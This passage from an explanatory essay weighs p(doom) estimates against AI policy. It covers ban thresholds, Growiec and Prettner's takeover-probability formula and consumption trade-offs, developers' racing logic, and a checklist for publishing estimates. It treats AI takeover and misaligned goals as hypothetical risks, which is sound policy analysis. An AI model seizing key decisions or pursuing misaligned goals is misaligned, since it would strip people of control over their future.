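Suppose a ban on superintelligence would remove 90% of the existential risk. Someone who puts that risk at 95% should accept the ban if it sacrifices no more than about 86% of what is at stake. The limit is 9% for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and 0.09% for someone who puts it at 0.1%. This largely explains why Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of catastrophe, demand a worldwide halt.

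Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk higher than MacAskill does, but that doesn't explain why they see so little value in his long list of partial measures. At the same effectiveness, those measures would be worth more to them than to him. The difference must come from what they think the measures would achieve. To use invented figures, if Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a measure would remove only a hundredth of a 95% risk, it is worth 0.95% of what is at stake to them. If MacAskill believes that it would remove a fifth of a 10% risk, it is worth 2% to him. Someone could therefore be far more worried than MacAskill and still have less reason to fund the measure. The middle camp also divides over policy, as Irving's support for a pause shows.

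In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour more ordinary regulation. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. No p(doom) is high enough to justify a measure that would increase the risk, so persuading them to raise their estimate might not change the policy they favour. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but expects the necessary interventions to be more familiar than either side suggests.

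Sceptics of AI doom don't always support regulation. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions* (2026) describes effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development for its medical and economic benefits, and a nationalist "tech right" that fears regulation would let China overtake the United States.

People in all three camps could still support preparing for pandemics without agreeing about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, agree with the safety movement that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report from a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per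 person a year in most countries. At $2 for each of 8 billion people, that is $16 billion a year, while 5% of a $100 trillion economy is $5 trillion. Preparation would therefore pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of such a pandemic by about a third of a percentage point, before counting any lives saved.

### What a planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner would do on humanity's behalf. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and define four probabilities: that it arrives (p₁), that it takes over key decisions (p₂), that its goals are then misaligned (p₃), and that initially good goals later go wrong and can't be corrected (p₄). Their "takeover" includes handing decisions to AI that shares human values, so it is broader than the usual term. The formula is:

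p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Setting all four inputs to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%. Growiec and Prettner stress that they chose such values for illustration, and that different values can give the same p(doom) but very different prospects for growth.

The planner weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the model represents by a number θ (theta):

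u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and u is the resulting wellbeing, which falls to zero at death. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and wellbeing can rise without limit. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which agree with most estimates of how people treat risk in their own lives.

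A simplified version shows the difference. Suppose that people now consume ten times what they need to survive, that this would otherwise stay constant, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone immediately. (These are illustrative assumptions, not Growiec and Prettner's calibration.)

| The planner would | If θ = 1 | If θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept this much risk for a hundredfold rise in consumption | 67% | 10% |
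| Give up this much consumption for ever to remove a 1% risk | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Give up this much consumption for ever to remove a 10% risk | 21% | 47% |

In their full model, Growiec and Prettner also find that a social planner would pay a lot to prevent even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop AI at all if the risk can't be removed. If the model allows wellbeing to rise without limit, developing AI can be worth the risk, but the planner would still pay a lot to make it safer. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

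In the model, when θ is 2, giving up a tenth of consumption also sacrifices only about 1.2% of what people would lose by dying. A measure that required this sacrifice and halved the risk would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 2.5%, rather than 20%, so the people who put the risk at 5% and 40% would now agree on it.

These results show how much it would be worth paying for a given reduction in risk, but not whether anyone knows how to achieve it. Growiec and Prettner also warn that economists have rarely applied this kind of formula to extinction, and that people's caution about their own consumption may not match how cautious humanity should be about its survival.

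### Developers who expect a 10–25% risk

Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all put the risk at roughly 10–25% while their companies continue to build more powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think public awareness of this is partly why Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention. The charge against the three men is that nobody who believed such an estimate would keep building.

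The usual argument for building AI despite the risk is that one company can't stop the technology by leaving. Suppose a careful developer puts the risk at 20% if the company stays in the race and 22% if it leaves the race to less careful rivals. Staying then lowers the risk by two percentage points, so the developer can believe the 20% estimate and keep working without contradiction. If a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 5%, the same developer should want one. Growiec and Prettner compare the race to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, even though everyone might be better off changing together.

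Some public statements fit this answer. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. According to Texas Public Radio, Coxon's accusations prompted Amodei and other AI chief executives to call for a slowdown. But a company gives up little just by calling for collective action. It would be more convincing if it backed enforceable limits that also bound its own work, and said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

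The answer also depends on whether the company makes the race safer overall. If its care lowers the risk by two percentage points but its presence makes rivals hurry, which adds three, it should leave. Every company has a motive to believe it is more careful than the others, which can't be true of all of them.

A developer might instead argue that the benefits justify the risk. At θ = 1, the simplified planner would accept a 67% risk for a hundredfold rise in consumption, so this position isn't necessarily inconsistent either. But the same reader who compared 2% with 17% pointed out that much of the chance of survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, and those don't bring the promised abundance. If all four of Growiec and Prettner's probabilities are 50%, humanity has an 81% chance of escaping doom but only a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting AI that takes charge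 and stays aligned.

Being consistent doesn't give a developer the right to take the risk for everyone else. A person who would accept a one-in-five chance of death for great wealth can be consistent, but that doesn't entitle them to accept it for their neighbours. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and company executives with unusually little fear of existential risk will make the decision.

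### Publishing or reading an estimate

Anyone publishing an estimate should provide the following, and a reader should look for it:

- The date, outcome, deadline and assumptions, so that nobody mistakes a conditional estimate of takeover for a forecast of extinction.
- How the author reached the figure. It may come from separate steps, a judgement about the whole, or other people's estimates. If it comes from steps, each needs its own number.
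- A range, with a reason for each end, and any probability the author has left unassigned.
- The evidence that would raise or lower the estimate, and by roughly how much.
- The decision it is meant to inform, what the proposed measure would achieve and cost, and whether the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.
- What the author stands to gain if people believe it, and what the author is doing differently because of it.

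Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within a decade at more than 10%, which makes the outcome and the deadline clear. But "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%, and those could justify very different policies. He gives much of the reasoning in his November 2025 essay, but someone who saw only the post would have had to find it.
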